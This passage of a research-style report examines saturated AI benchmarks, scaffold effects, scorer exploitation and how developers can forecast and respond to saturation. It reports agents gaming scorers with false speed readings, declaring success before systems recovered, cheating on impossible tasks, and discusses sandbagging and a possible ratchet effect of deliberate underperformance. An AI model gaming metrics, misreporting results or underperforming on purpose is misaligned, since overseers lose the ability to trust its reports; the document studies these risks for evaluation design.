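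Developers also need time to prepare, and safeguards may come too late if a developer waits for clear evidence before improving security. Anthropic warned investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had occurred, and that this could happen again. The company later postponed the next major stage of training from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen its safeguards. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that no incident or specific concern prompted the delay.

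The main objection is that a developer can almost never prove that a capability is absent. A rule that requires safeguards whenever it can't may cover every new model, including many that don't need them. The classification then no longer distinguishes dangerous models from merely untested ones, and the developer has less reason to pay for a better test. It is also unclear what evidence would then justify removing the safeguards.

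Fable's safeguards hinder some people doing legitimate work, because they block most biology research tasks and high-risk security work such as testing a network's defences. Anthropic lets approved organisations apply for the less restricted version, but applying takes time, and small research groups may find it harder to qualify.

These objections are weaker for less burdensome measures. Writing a risk report is a small burden compared with delaying a model or refusing whole categories of request, so a much lower probability of danger can justify it. Better engineering can also make a safeguard less burdensome. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers its protections equally robust. If the burden halves in the virus example, safeguards become worthwhile at a probability of 5%, and the developer should add them even after the model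 fails the test.

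## Should the next metric be harder, unbounded or of another kind?

A developer with a saturated metric can set harder tasks, join old tasks into long chains, switch to a score with no maximum, or keep the tasks and measure something else, such as cost or reliability. Harder tasks give scores room to improve again, but sometimes only for a few months. A score with no maximum can't saturate in the usual way, but agents can still exploit it. New measurements on old tasks are often the least expensive way to learn something, though they use small samples. The choice also changes what agents and developers work on.

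### Harder tasks

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, but the top models scored below 1% at launch, according to Semafor. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

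With the Standard harness (ARC Prize's word for a scaffold), a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
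| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra has plenty of room to improve on the games with one scaffold and almost none with the other, so whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the scaffold as well as the tasks. ARC Prize now reports both results. It uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness. One objection is that few people would use a model without the memory features its developer built for it, so the 37 points missing with the Standard harness may reflect a handicap that most users never face.

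Comparing scores from the two scaffolds is worse than using either one throughout. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had published the same comparison itself.

Developers can raise their scores on a harder test without building a better model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a large gain to retaining reasoning and condensing conversations, with no change to the model. Agents can also build their own tools. When Astra could run code, it wrote programs for individual games, including a maze solver and a model of how the guards moved. Writing such programs is a useful skill, but the people in ARC Prize's tests had no such tools, so their scores are no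 longer comparable with Astra's.

ARC Prize also counts actions, and had expected AI to need more actions than people even after AI could finish the games. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The count can still rank models, but within six months it stopped separating people from the best AI.

### Problems that nobody has solved

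Open research problems leave the most room for improvement, since nobody can have memorised the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

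Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. An agent that optimises for this benchmark produces new mathematics, which is useful even if the score is a poor measure of ability. Few other metrics have this advantage.

However, a test separates models as poorly when they score 3% as when they score 97%. If two equally able models solved two conjectures between them, one model would get both about half the time. Astra solved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, which is better evidence of its ability than the score. The score is also all or nothing, so an agent gets no sign of partial progress that it could use to improve.

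Comparing models over time is harder still. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Later models may see those solutions in training. Epoch's remedy is to drop every conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. If all 17 were dropped, 51 would remain, and every earlier model would score zero on them. The remaining set would probably also be harder, because the easier conjectures are likely to have been solved first. A score of 4% on it could be a much bigger achievement than Astra's 3% on the original set.

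Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, also acknowledge that the conjectures are not fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum). One new insight might settle all seven and raise the score by ten points, although they would find that surprising.

Such problems are expensive to attempt. In the benchmark run, Astra solved two at a total cost of about $20,000. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total to five solutions for more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 each.

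Someone also has to check the answers, and the method of checking changes what the benchmark rewards. Checking a proof in Lean takes almost no effort, but the model has to translate its argument into code. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture earlier in 2026, the proof was 18 pages long and a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Developers who train for this benchmark will train partly for skill in Lean, and a model with a correct argument can still score zero if it fails to translate it.

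Another approach is to use only problems whose solution is an object that a program can test, such as a graph, as Epoch did in an earlier collection. Each problem needs its own checking program, and Epoch sells access to these programs to help fund the work. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* names OpenAI as the only buyer. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Epoch had to remove two problems whose programs might have missed correct solutions, and it estimates that 10 to 40% of the collection is unsolvable. The highest attainable score could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 90%, and nobody knows which problems to exclude. Human experts can judge a wider range of work, but one project that used them needed thirty referees to review 39 submissions, and they would have to repeat the work for every new model.

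### Chains of easier tasks

An easier way to lower the scores is to combine old tasks. *Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) joins subproblems from subjects such as coding, mathematics and visual reasoning into composite problems. The leading model, GPT-5.5, scored 43.3%.

Much of the drop in scores on such tests can come from errors compounding across steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 13-step chain in which every step must be right only 0.9¹³ ≈ 25% of the time.

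| Success on each step | Success on 13 steps | Success on 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 12% |
| 95% | 51% | 36% |
| 98% | 77% | 67% |
| 99% | 88% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98.7% | 98.0% |

Scoring steps in chains of 13 makes the gap between a model that gets 98% of steps right and one that gets 99% right look eleven times wider, but it doesn't make the gap easier to distinguish from chance. If a developer scores 1,300 steps individually, the better model leads by 2.1 standard errors, compared with 2.0 when the same steps are grouped into 100 chains, so under these assumptions chaining adds no information.

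A chain measures a new ability only if models do better or worse on it than their single-step scores predict. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 19 models in *APIFlow-Bench*. They work at Postman, which makes tools for APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data. The models passed 93% of single tasks and 74% of 20-task chains, or 61% counting chains that no model passed. That was 33 points higher than multiplying the single-task scores would predict.

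Some of this surplus may be real skill, such as noticing a mistake and recovering from it. But the grading checks only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on, not all 20 tasks in a chain. Successful runs on these chains used a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per task. Many chains therefore required fewer than 20 tasks, which would produce a surplus without any extra ability.

Excluding the chains that no model passed, 77% of the failed runs brought the system to the correct final state and got only the final answer wrong, so length was not the main cause of failure either. A developer who wanted a higher score would do best to improve how the model reports its results rather than its long-range planning.

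*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the steep drop expected from multiplying the pass rates of individual checkpoints. Agents passed 23 to 44% of the checkpoints but completed fewer than 4% of the tasks. In one near miss, Claude Opus 4.6 dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March. Requiring every checkpoint to pass increases the penalty for an ordinary error like this, but avoiding it takes no new ability.

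Other failures appear only when tasks are chained. *ChainWorld* (2026) analysed 320 failed runs on chains of desktop tasks. The most common fault, at about 60%, was again a near miss, such as a file with a wrong value in it. But some agents kept working on the first task and barely began the rest, and others put in much less effort once later tasks arrived.

Chains therefore do some of both, and a developer can tell which by also publishing the single-step scores. Chains can be a good target even when they measure nothing new. For someone who needs 20 correct steps in a row, raising single-step success from 95% to 98% nearly doubles the chance of finishing. But a chain of fixed length will also saturate as the steps become more reliable.

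### Scores with no maximum

*InferenceBench* (2026) gives an agent a language model, one graphics processor and two hours to set up a server that answers requests as fast as possible. The score is the speed-up over a basic version. Fifteen agents attempted each of four variants three times, making 180 runs.

Removing a metric's ceiling doesn't by itself keep an agent looking for better ideas. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged an 8.08-fold speed-up in two hours. A simple automatic search through the settings of one server program reached 11.53-fold in the same time, so the agents had room to improve. They were told to keep going until time ran out, but most explored very little. About 94% of runs ended with the same server program, and the median run tried one set of non-default settings.

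More time didn't help much either. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 2.42 after one hour, 3.37 after two, 3.31 after four and 3.24 after eight. The small declines after two hours are well within the noise, though the researchers attribute them partly to more failed and invalid runs, including some flagged for exploiting the scorer.

An unbounded score may also fail to separate agents reliably. The second-best agent, GLM-5, averaged 6.20. Its seemingly large gap to the best agent is only about one standard error, because each agent had only three runs per variant.

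Exploitation is still possible with an unbounded metric, and it can raise a score by more than on a bounded test. Cheating can add at most nine points to an honest score of 91 out of 100, whereas one false speed reading can exceed every honest result. In one run, a server's recorded speed was 118 million tokens per second, which InferenceBench attributes to interference with the measurement. The same server passed the accuracy check, which required at least 95% of the original model's 128 correct answers out of 500. That set the threshold at 121.6, and the server got 122.

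The accuracy check is a bounded metric with a pass mark of 122 correct answers. Further correct answers don't improve the result, so an agent has a reason to sacrifice accuracy for speed down to that limit. Raising the pass mark would reduce the sacrifice but wouldn't catch false speed readings. InferenceBench uses an AI judge to catch those. The judge flagged 11 of the 180 runs, which were then counted as having no speed-up. When people audited 50 runs, they found one violation that the judge had missed and no false accusations. An unbounded metric also has no perfect score to end a run, as happened in AgentPressureBench, so the agent has a reason to game the scorer for as long as the run lasts.

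The final number also mixes speed with reliability, because a run that leaves no valid server counts as a speed-up of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 2.25 with the default instructions. The researchers then told it to change one thing at a time, log every result and keep the last 15 minutes for checks. Its valid runs rose from 5 of 12 to 11 of 12, and its average rose to 8.61. A large part of that gain came from leaving a valid server more often, so the averages alone could overstate how much faster the agent's servers became.

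### What a full benchmark can still measure

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers are too quick to replace benchmarks. The researchers studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent gets the code, data and basic documentation of a published paper and has to reproduce its results. The benchmark had 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences.

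After one agent came close to full marks, the researchers searched the logs of the best agents, using language models and their own checks. They found 15 errors, such as wrong answer keys and unsolvable tasks, and 20 tasks with shortcuts that let an agent answer without reproducing the paper. They say these faults were hard to find earlier because weaker agents didn't get far enough to run into them. This explanation is convincing for the shortcuts, but people could have found at least some of the wrong answers sooner by reproducing the papers again, though that would have taken a lot of work. The replacements for SWE-bench suggest that a new benchmark would have had faults too.

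The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new. The corrections made the scores more trustworthy, but the benchmark is still saturated. One agent scores 100% and several score 97.4%, which is one task fewer.

The researchers also built a set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, to test whether the agents had merely adapted to the benchmark. Twelve agents scored between 84.2% and 100%. These scores suggest that the skill carries over to other fields, but the highest and lowest differ by only three tasks, so the set could reveal only a large drop in performance.

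Costs varied much more than accuracy. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. That difference is useful to buyers but less useful as a record of technical progress, because companies can change their prices at any time. Counting tokens avoids this problem but ranks the agents differently. Both measures make sense only alongside accuracy, since an agent that gives up immediately costs little and uses few tokens.

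The scaffold mattered as well. GPT-5.4 with medium effort scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% with CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher with CORE-Agent (100%) than with Anthropic's Claude Code (92.3%), though its reasoning settings also differed. A leaderboard that lists only models would not show these differences.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but its outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues also infer from this that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve, but chance could produce much the same result. If every attempt at every task had an independent 82.1% chance of success, two runs with the same scaffold would differ on about 11.5 tasks on average. Real attempts are probably more repeatable than that, so the scaffold may well have an effect, but measuring it would require repeated runs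 with each scaffold.

### Confidence and consistency

Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times and asked them afterwards how likely they were to be right. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%. Agents were less confident when their commands had produced errors, although these errors were unrelated to whether the agent eventually failed. None of the agents identified its own failures better than chance.

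A user who relied on these estimates would recheck much correct work and still miss the mistakes. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem. But average confidence is easy to optimise without helping the user, since an agent that always answered "93%" would match its success rate almost perfectly and give no warning of any particular failure. The ability to tell failures from successes is a better target, but it is harder to measure on a saturated benchmark, where five runs of 39 tasks at 93% accuracy yield only about 14 failures per agent.

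More accurate agents were also more consistent from run to run. Part of this is arithmetic, because consistency has to approach its maximum as accuracy does. If every task has an 85% chance of success, two runs of the same task will agree about 75% of the time, and at 97% they will agree 94% of the time.

Other kinds of measurement can saturate too. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles, 2026) reused a 2024 test of office tasks. In two years, the best agent's completion rate had risen from 43% to 89%, while the share of tasks on which it did unintended harm, such as emailing the wrong person, had fallen from 26% to 2.5%. Reusing the old tasks gave a clear record of progress on safety as well as skill, but the harm rate now has little room left to fall.

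People who have to choose, price or supervise an agent therefore have a strong reason to keep old benchmarks. Developers who want to know whether a new model is more capable than the last have less reason to, because cost and confidence don't measure capability. Keeping the old benchmark and adding a harder one to compare capability would serve both purposes.

### People working with agents

High scores on a benchmark don't show that an agent saves anyone time. To test whether one does, Nadgir and colleagues chose 20 papers in machine learning and social science and had five people each try to reproduce one result from each of ten papers. Each person used an agent (Codex CLI running GPT-5.4) for five papers and no generative AI for the other five, in random order. They had up to three hours per paper.

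Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true difference may be larger, because 5 of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the time limit and none of the sessions with it did.

The result is statistically significant, but all five participants co-wrote the study and knew which sessions involved the agent. The study measured speed and not correctness, because no independently verified answers existed for these papers. If people checked less carefully when the agent did the work, the time they saved would have counted as a benefit.

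The agent also did almost everything by itself in 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, so the study mostly compares an agent with a person. The six sessions in which people stepped in are the most relevant to how well the two work together, but they are too few to settle that question.

Time saved is closer to what users want than a benchmark score, and developers who optimised for it would have reason to make agents easier to correct and supervise. But it is slow to measure. This small study took 50 sessions to evaluate one agent, and the participants can't reproduce the same papers again when the next model comes out.

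### Reliability close to 100%

Repeating each task shows whether an agent is reliable or just succeeds often. Suppose two agents average 90%, but one always fails the same tenth of the tasks and the other fails at random. If each tries every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 90% of the tasks and the second on 59%. The first is more dependable, and its user can learn which tasks to avoid. Across the 19 models tested on APIFlow-Bench, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts varied by only seven points, while the share solved all five times varied by 44.

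*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard for success. An agent has an hour to repair a faulty software system, such as an online shop or a messaging service. It passes only if the system then works under continuing traffic and the repair lasts, with no damage to protected data or settings. Ten combinations of model and scaffold were tested on 20 tasks, for 3,000 runs in all, and the best pass rate was 64.3%. A simpler check at the end of the run would have missed 782 of the 1,948 failures, in which the change was in place when the agent reported that it had finished but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger of the fault.

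In 1,638 runs the agent made every change in the reference solution, yet 672 of these runs still failed. In about half of the failures, the agent declared success before the system had recovered. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by continuing to change settings it had already corrected. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with knowing when to stop. On a leaderboard that keeps an agent's best score, another attempt can't lower that score, but here one unnecessary change could turn a pass into a failure.

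The paper's subtitle refers to "the last nine of reliability", for example the step from 99% to 99.9%. Its agents are far from that level, and its experiment was too small to confirm it even if they had reached it. Each agent attempted 20 tasks three times each at a given reasoning effort, for a total of 60 runs. Even 60 successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate was above about 95%. A tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to establish 99.9%. At Astra's average of $3.28 per run, this would cost roughly $10,000 in model fees for one agent, and the result would apply only to those 20 tasks.

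## How can developers anticipate saturation and respond to it?

Developers can estimate when a benchmark will saturate by extrapolating its scores, but the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. When they give a metric to an agent, it is more useful to measure how far the score can improve before the run starts, and to decide in advance what to do when it can't improve further. The evidence for these precautions ranges from firm arithmetic to single anecdotes.

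### Extrapolating a score

Benchmark scores usually rise more slowly near the maximum, so the logit scale is a better guide to when a benchmark will saturate than a straight line through the raw scores. Suppose the best score rises from 40% to 70% in six months. On the logit scale, that is a rise from −0.41 to 0.85, or 0.21 logits a month. A score of 95% is 2.94 logits, another 2.10 away, so the best score should reach it in about ten months if the trend holds. A straight line would predict 95% in five months and 100% in six. On a test of 1,000 questions, sampling error alone makes the ten-month estimate uncertain by about two months either way.

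Projecting the trend forward adds uncertainty too. Owen (2024) predicted scores from the amount of computing used in training, extrapolating to models trained with ten times as much. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks within BIG-Bench. In the example, a model that scores 6 points below the predicted 95% is about four months behind schedule, and one 18 points below is about eight months behind.

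Faulty tasks can make a forecast badly wrong. In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. At that pace on the logit scale, it would have taken more than two years to reach 95%. But OpenAI's audit suggested an attainable maximum of about 83.6%. As shares of that maximum, the two scores are 89.6% and 96.8%, so the benchmark was already nearly saturated. Progress was also faster on this corrected scale, at 0.21 logits a month, so the apparent slowdown may have come entirely from the faulty tasks. The correction is rough, since models passed some tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

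A few record scores are evidently not enough to estimate a benchmark's maximum score without auditing its items. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted curves to record scores, and the curves levelled off at 94% on MMLU and 92% on GPQA Diamond. But the same method gave HumanEval an impossible maximum of 104%, and a straight line fitted the MMLU scores almost as well as the best curve did.

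New methods can also break a trend. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes benchmarks where scores stagnated and then jumped, so a flat stretch doesn't prove that progress has ended. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) found that S-shaped growth fitted past capabilities much better than exponential growth did, but it tested the curves on the same data it had used to fit them. It acknowledges that its forecast depends on whether one expects another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

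Finally, a forecast depends on the test conditions staying the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one scaffold and 98.6% with another, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at the pace in the example. Anyone plotting a trend should therefore use scores from a single scaffold or start a new series when the scaffold changes.

### Linking old tests to new ones

A trend on a single benchmark ends when the benchmark fills up. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to continue it by putting many benchmarks on a common scale. Their method applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

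score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. The method estimates all three together from published scores. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on that scale.

Developers can link an old test to a new one through models that have been run on both. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.2 and the old one has a difficulty of 140. A model that scores 90% on the old test has a capability of about 151. If it scores 20% on the new test, the new test's difficulty is about 158. A later model that scores 60% on the new test then has a capability of about 160. It would have scored about 98% on the old test, so its lead over the earlier model would have looked small there. In practice, one shared model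 isn't enough, because developers also have to estimate the slopes.

The method can work with many missing scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. But the scores have to overlap on tests that still separate the models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, after adjustments. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, first fits a set of anchor benchmarks that link older and newer models. It excludes tests that no longer separate recent models, leaving ten anchors. A developer who plans to replace a test should therefore run the new one while the old one still separates models.

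According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, Epoch also rescales scores before combining them, so that the score expected from random guessing becomes 0% and the highest attainable score becomes 100%. In the first version of FrontierMath, 40% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty, so a raw Tier 4 score of 30% counts as 50%.

A ranking of models can hold when the tests and data change. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler item response model to the results of individual tasks from a different mix of benchmarks, and its ranking agreed with Epoch's. The comparison used only the order of the models, so it supports the ranking more than the size of the gaps between models.

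Even on the common scale, each test loses resolution near its top. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would determine a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, and a score of 95% only to within 4 points. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so the first margin corresponds to about three weeks of progress and the second to about three and a half months. The post calls its calculation a toy model, and the assumption of constant noise probably exaggerates the uncertainty at 95%.

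The index also reduces a model to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that involves images. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that developers can raise a model's index by optimising for the benchmarks in it. The index has no maximum, but it needs a steady supply of unsaturated tests to keep measuring the best models.

### Predicted and actual lifespans

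Developers can estimate a benchmark's lifespan from its slope and the pace of progress. Epoch calculates that expected scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on the first ARC-AGI and about 35 points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The table converts these figures into time at the pace of the best models since September 2024 and at the slower pace of models without reasoning.

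| Benchmark | Time from 20% to 80% at 14 points a year | At 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11 months | 2.2 years |
| WeirdML | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |

A forecaster who expected the slower pace to continue would have more than doubled the expected lifespan of both tests.

Even when the estimate of overall pace is right, the calculation can be wrong for a single benchmark. In the sensor post's model, FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rise from 50% to 95% over about 14 ECI points. On that curve, the rise from the initial best score of about 5% (8% after correction for faulty problems) to 97.6% should have taken about 30 points, or roughly 26 months, but it took 14 months. Models may have improved faster at mathematics than in general, or the estimated slope may be wrong.

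The difficulty of new tests is also hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates it, because most models score near the bottom of a new test, where the curve is almost flat. If so, lifespans forecast from these estimates would be too long, which is a good reason to prepare a replacement early.

Forecasts of general progress have done better. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that leading models gained 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, or about 13 to 16 ECI points, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the conversion. The later estimate of 14 points a year is within that range, though it partly covers the same period and Epoch has since changed how it fits the index.

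Ho and colleagues also found signs that progress sped up to 0.69 units a year in spring 2024. A projection based only on this faster pace would have given 16 to 20 points, which looks too high. A similar projection from September 2024 would have been slightly too low, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards.

Benchmark designers have also been surprised, as ARC Prize was by the number of actions that models needed on ARC-AGI-3. A developer should probably treat any lifespan estimate as uncertain by at least a factor of two and check it whenever a new kind of model appears.

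### Before the run

An agent can use up a metric's headroom in hours, so a yearly trend is little help to a developer about to start a run. The best preparation is to submit a strong but simple solution before the run, because a weak one would make the headroom look larger than it is. For the mathematics test, the developer could train the small model on a standard dataset with a standard method. If the trained model scores 96% and the attainable maximum is 97%, the agent has almost no room to improve the score.

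This step would have shown, before the agents started, that almost any submission got full marks on Arcadia's metric. It can also show that there is plenty of room for improvement. On InferenceBench, for example, a simple search beat the best agent. Nobody seems to have compared runs with and without such a check, but it takes little effort and the reasoning behind it is simple.

Next, the developer should estimate the scoring noise by grading one submission about ten times. If training involves chance, the developer should also retrain the same solution with several seeds. Ten gradings give the standard deviation only to within about 25%, but that is enough to distinguish half a point from three points. When the headroom is two points and the standard deviation is three, an agent can raise its score more by resubmitting than by doing research. This step has the strongest evidence of any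 in this section, because the gain from repeated submissions can be calculated and several studies have measured noise of this size. The developer can then average several gradings or use a leaderboard such as the Ladder, which hides small gains.

The developer should also write down a rule for revising or retiring the metric. For example, a harder test might replace the metric when the best score comes within two standard errors of the attainable maximum and ten further submissions bring no confirmed gain. The developer keeps using the old test to check for lost abilities. They also score a few submissions of varied quality on both tests, so that later results can be compared with earlier ones.

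A written rule makes it harder to move a threshold just because a result is inconvenient. There is only indirect evidence that such a rule improves research runs, but writing one takes little effort. The same document can list the signs of gaming to look for. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* suggests that researchers who already have an impression of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find. With a list written in advance, they have something else to search for.

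### What to tell the agent

An agent's instructions should explain what the metric is for. "Raise the test score" and "make the model better at mathematics, which this test measures imperfectly" suggest different actions once the score stops rising. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In the polygon project described earlier, Claude kept trying new seeds even though its instructions named a hidden test as the true goal.

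*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a motivating prompt improved performance on tasks such as stacking blocks, but models still did far worse than their abilities should have allowed. Explicit bans on particular exploits have worked better than general statements of purpose, but it makes sense to include both.

The agent should also be able to report that the metric is saturated and stop. The best evidence for this is from *ImpossibleBench*, where the option to ask for human help reduced cheating, although the tasks were impossible, not saturated. The rest of the set-up has to allow stopping too, because an agent that must make 20 submissions, or is told to do more after every round, can't really stop.

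An agent could use such permission to avoid hard work, so the developer can ask for evidence with the report, such as repeated full scores, a list of the ideas the agent tried and a proposal for a harder test. A reviewer can check these in much less than the extra day the agent might otherwise spend on pointless submissions.

### During and after the run

Developers should watch for scores at the maximum, near-identical submissions and a growing gap between the agent's score and its score on a second hidden test. A count of accepted changes, like the one Bob proposed, can detect a loop that is stuck at the maximum score. Comparing each submission with earlier ones finds near-duplicates, and regrading the best of them shows whether its lead was luck. Arcadia's check-ins can add the agent's own account of what it is doing.

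A reader of Arcadia's post suggested that the research agent should submit only written instructions, which a separate agent would use to build the solution that gets scored. The reader wanted to make the work easier for people to understand. This should also make it harder to benefit from a lucky seed, since the second agent would train a new model. However, a good idea might fail because the instructions were unclear or the second agent made a mistake.

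A widening gap to the second test is a warning that the agent is fitting the first one or exploiting it. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) builds this warning into a system that sets problems for language models. (The "ratchet" in its title refers to the way knowledge accumulates, not to the economic effect discussed below.) The system normally changes the difficulty d by

η × (pass rate − target pass rate)

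where η controls the speed of adjustment. If the target is 50%, the pass rate is 90% and η is 0.5, the difficulty rises by 0.2. But if the gap to a held-out test reaches a set limit, the system lowers the difficulty by a fixed amount, whatever the pass rate.

A developer can also manually compare an agent's scores on its main test with its scores on a second test, and investigate a growing gap before making the task harder. This works only if the agent never sees its scores on the second test. A small gap may be due to chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its scores on two sets of 1,000 questions can differ by 3.5 points.

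If the agent has written a harder metric, someone else should validate it before the developer adopts it. They can start by scoring some solutions of known quality, including a deliberately bad one, and checking that the metric ranks them correctly. The final method should also pass a test that the agent didn't write, like the held-out benchmark Chen and colleagues used.

Developers also need to check individual questions. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), which describes a system of agents that builds benchmarks, tested 11 models to find questions that separated strong models from weak ones and questions that might favour weaker models. A full item response model and a simple comparison of the top and bottom models ranked the most useful questions similarly, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.93. Developers can therefore do much of this check with a spreadsheet.

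Neither calculation shows that a question measures the right thing, and both used answers from the same models. A question can separate strong models from weak ones because of an arbitrary formatting rule, so someone who understands the task still has to read the questions. This is hardest for the vague tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

### Saturating the metric on purpose

Arcadia's best run had a saturated metric, which is one reason to consider giving agents full marks from the start. The main objection is that this may leave them with nothing to guide their work. Agents whose scores can still rise can at least learn from them that an idea has failed, but agents with a saturated metric depend on tests they choose themselves.

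Arcadia's agents could work without a useful score because their task defined success clearly enough to guide them, which a request for "interesting findings about language models" would not do. One run and one rerun are too little evidence to recommend saturation as a method.

A more cautious option is to use the metric as a pass mark. In the mathematics example, every submission would have to keep the small model above 90% on the existing test, and the agent would gain nothing from a higher score. Its main task would be to explain which training data helped and to support the explanation with new experiments, which people would review. This removes some of the incentive to raise the score while keeping a check on quality. However, it requires more reviewing, and an agent may let quality fall to the pass mark, so it is worth trying on a small scale first.

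### The ratchet effect

Raising the target after every success can discourage improvement. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed the common practice of using current performance to set future targets. A factory that produces more this year earns a larger reward now but gets a harder target later, so its manager may hold back. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, notes that this problem was prominent in discussions of Soviet planning.

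A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a manager earns one point for every unit above the target, and next year's target equals this year's output. An extra unit earns one point this year but lowers next year's score by one point. If the manager values next year's points at 90% of this year's, the extra unit is worth only 0.1 points. If the target rises by only half of the excess each year, the extra unit is worth about 0.18 points, counting the losses in all later years. A manager who doesn't care about later years loses nothing by producing as much as possible.

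An agent therefore has a reason to hold back only if it is also trying to meet future targets. It has no such reason if its task ends with one score or if, as in the reinforcement learning described earlier, the software rewards each attempt separately. The risk that it will hold back is greater if a single run contains a series of rising targets and the agent's instructions or training reward its total success.

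There is good evidence that people hold back in this way. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment, but these effects nearly disappeared when they introduced labour market competition. Evidence from real organisations is harder to interpret, because earlier statistical tests could detect the effect where there was none, as Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) show in *The Ratchet Effect*. Developers could make a similar mistake with AI agents, because a lucky score raises the target and an ordinary score then looks like reduced effort.

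No one appears to have directly tested the ratchet effect in AI agents. The nearest evidence concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. *AI Sandbagging* showed that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus can underperform selectively when prompted to, and that models can aim for a particular score. It did not show that models would choose to underperform without being told to.

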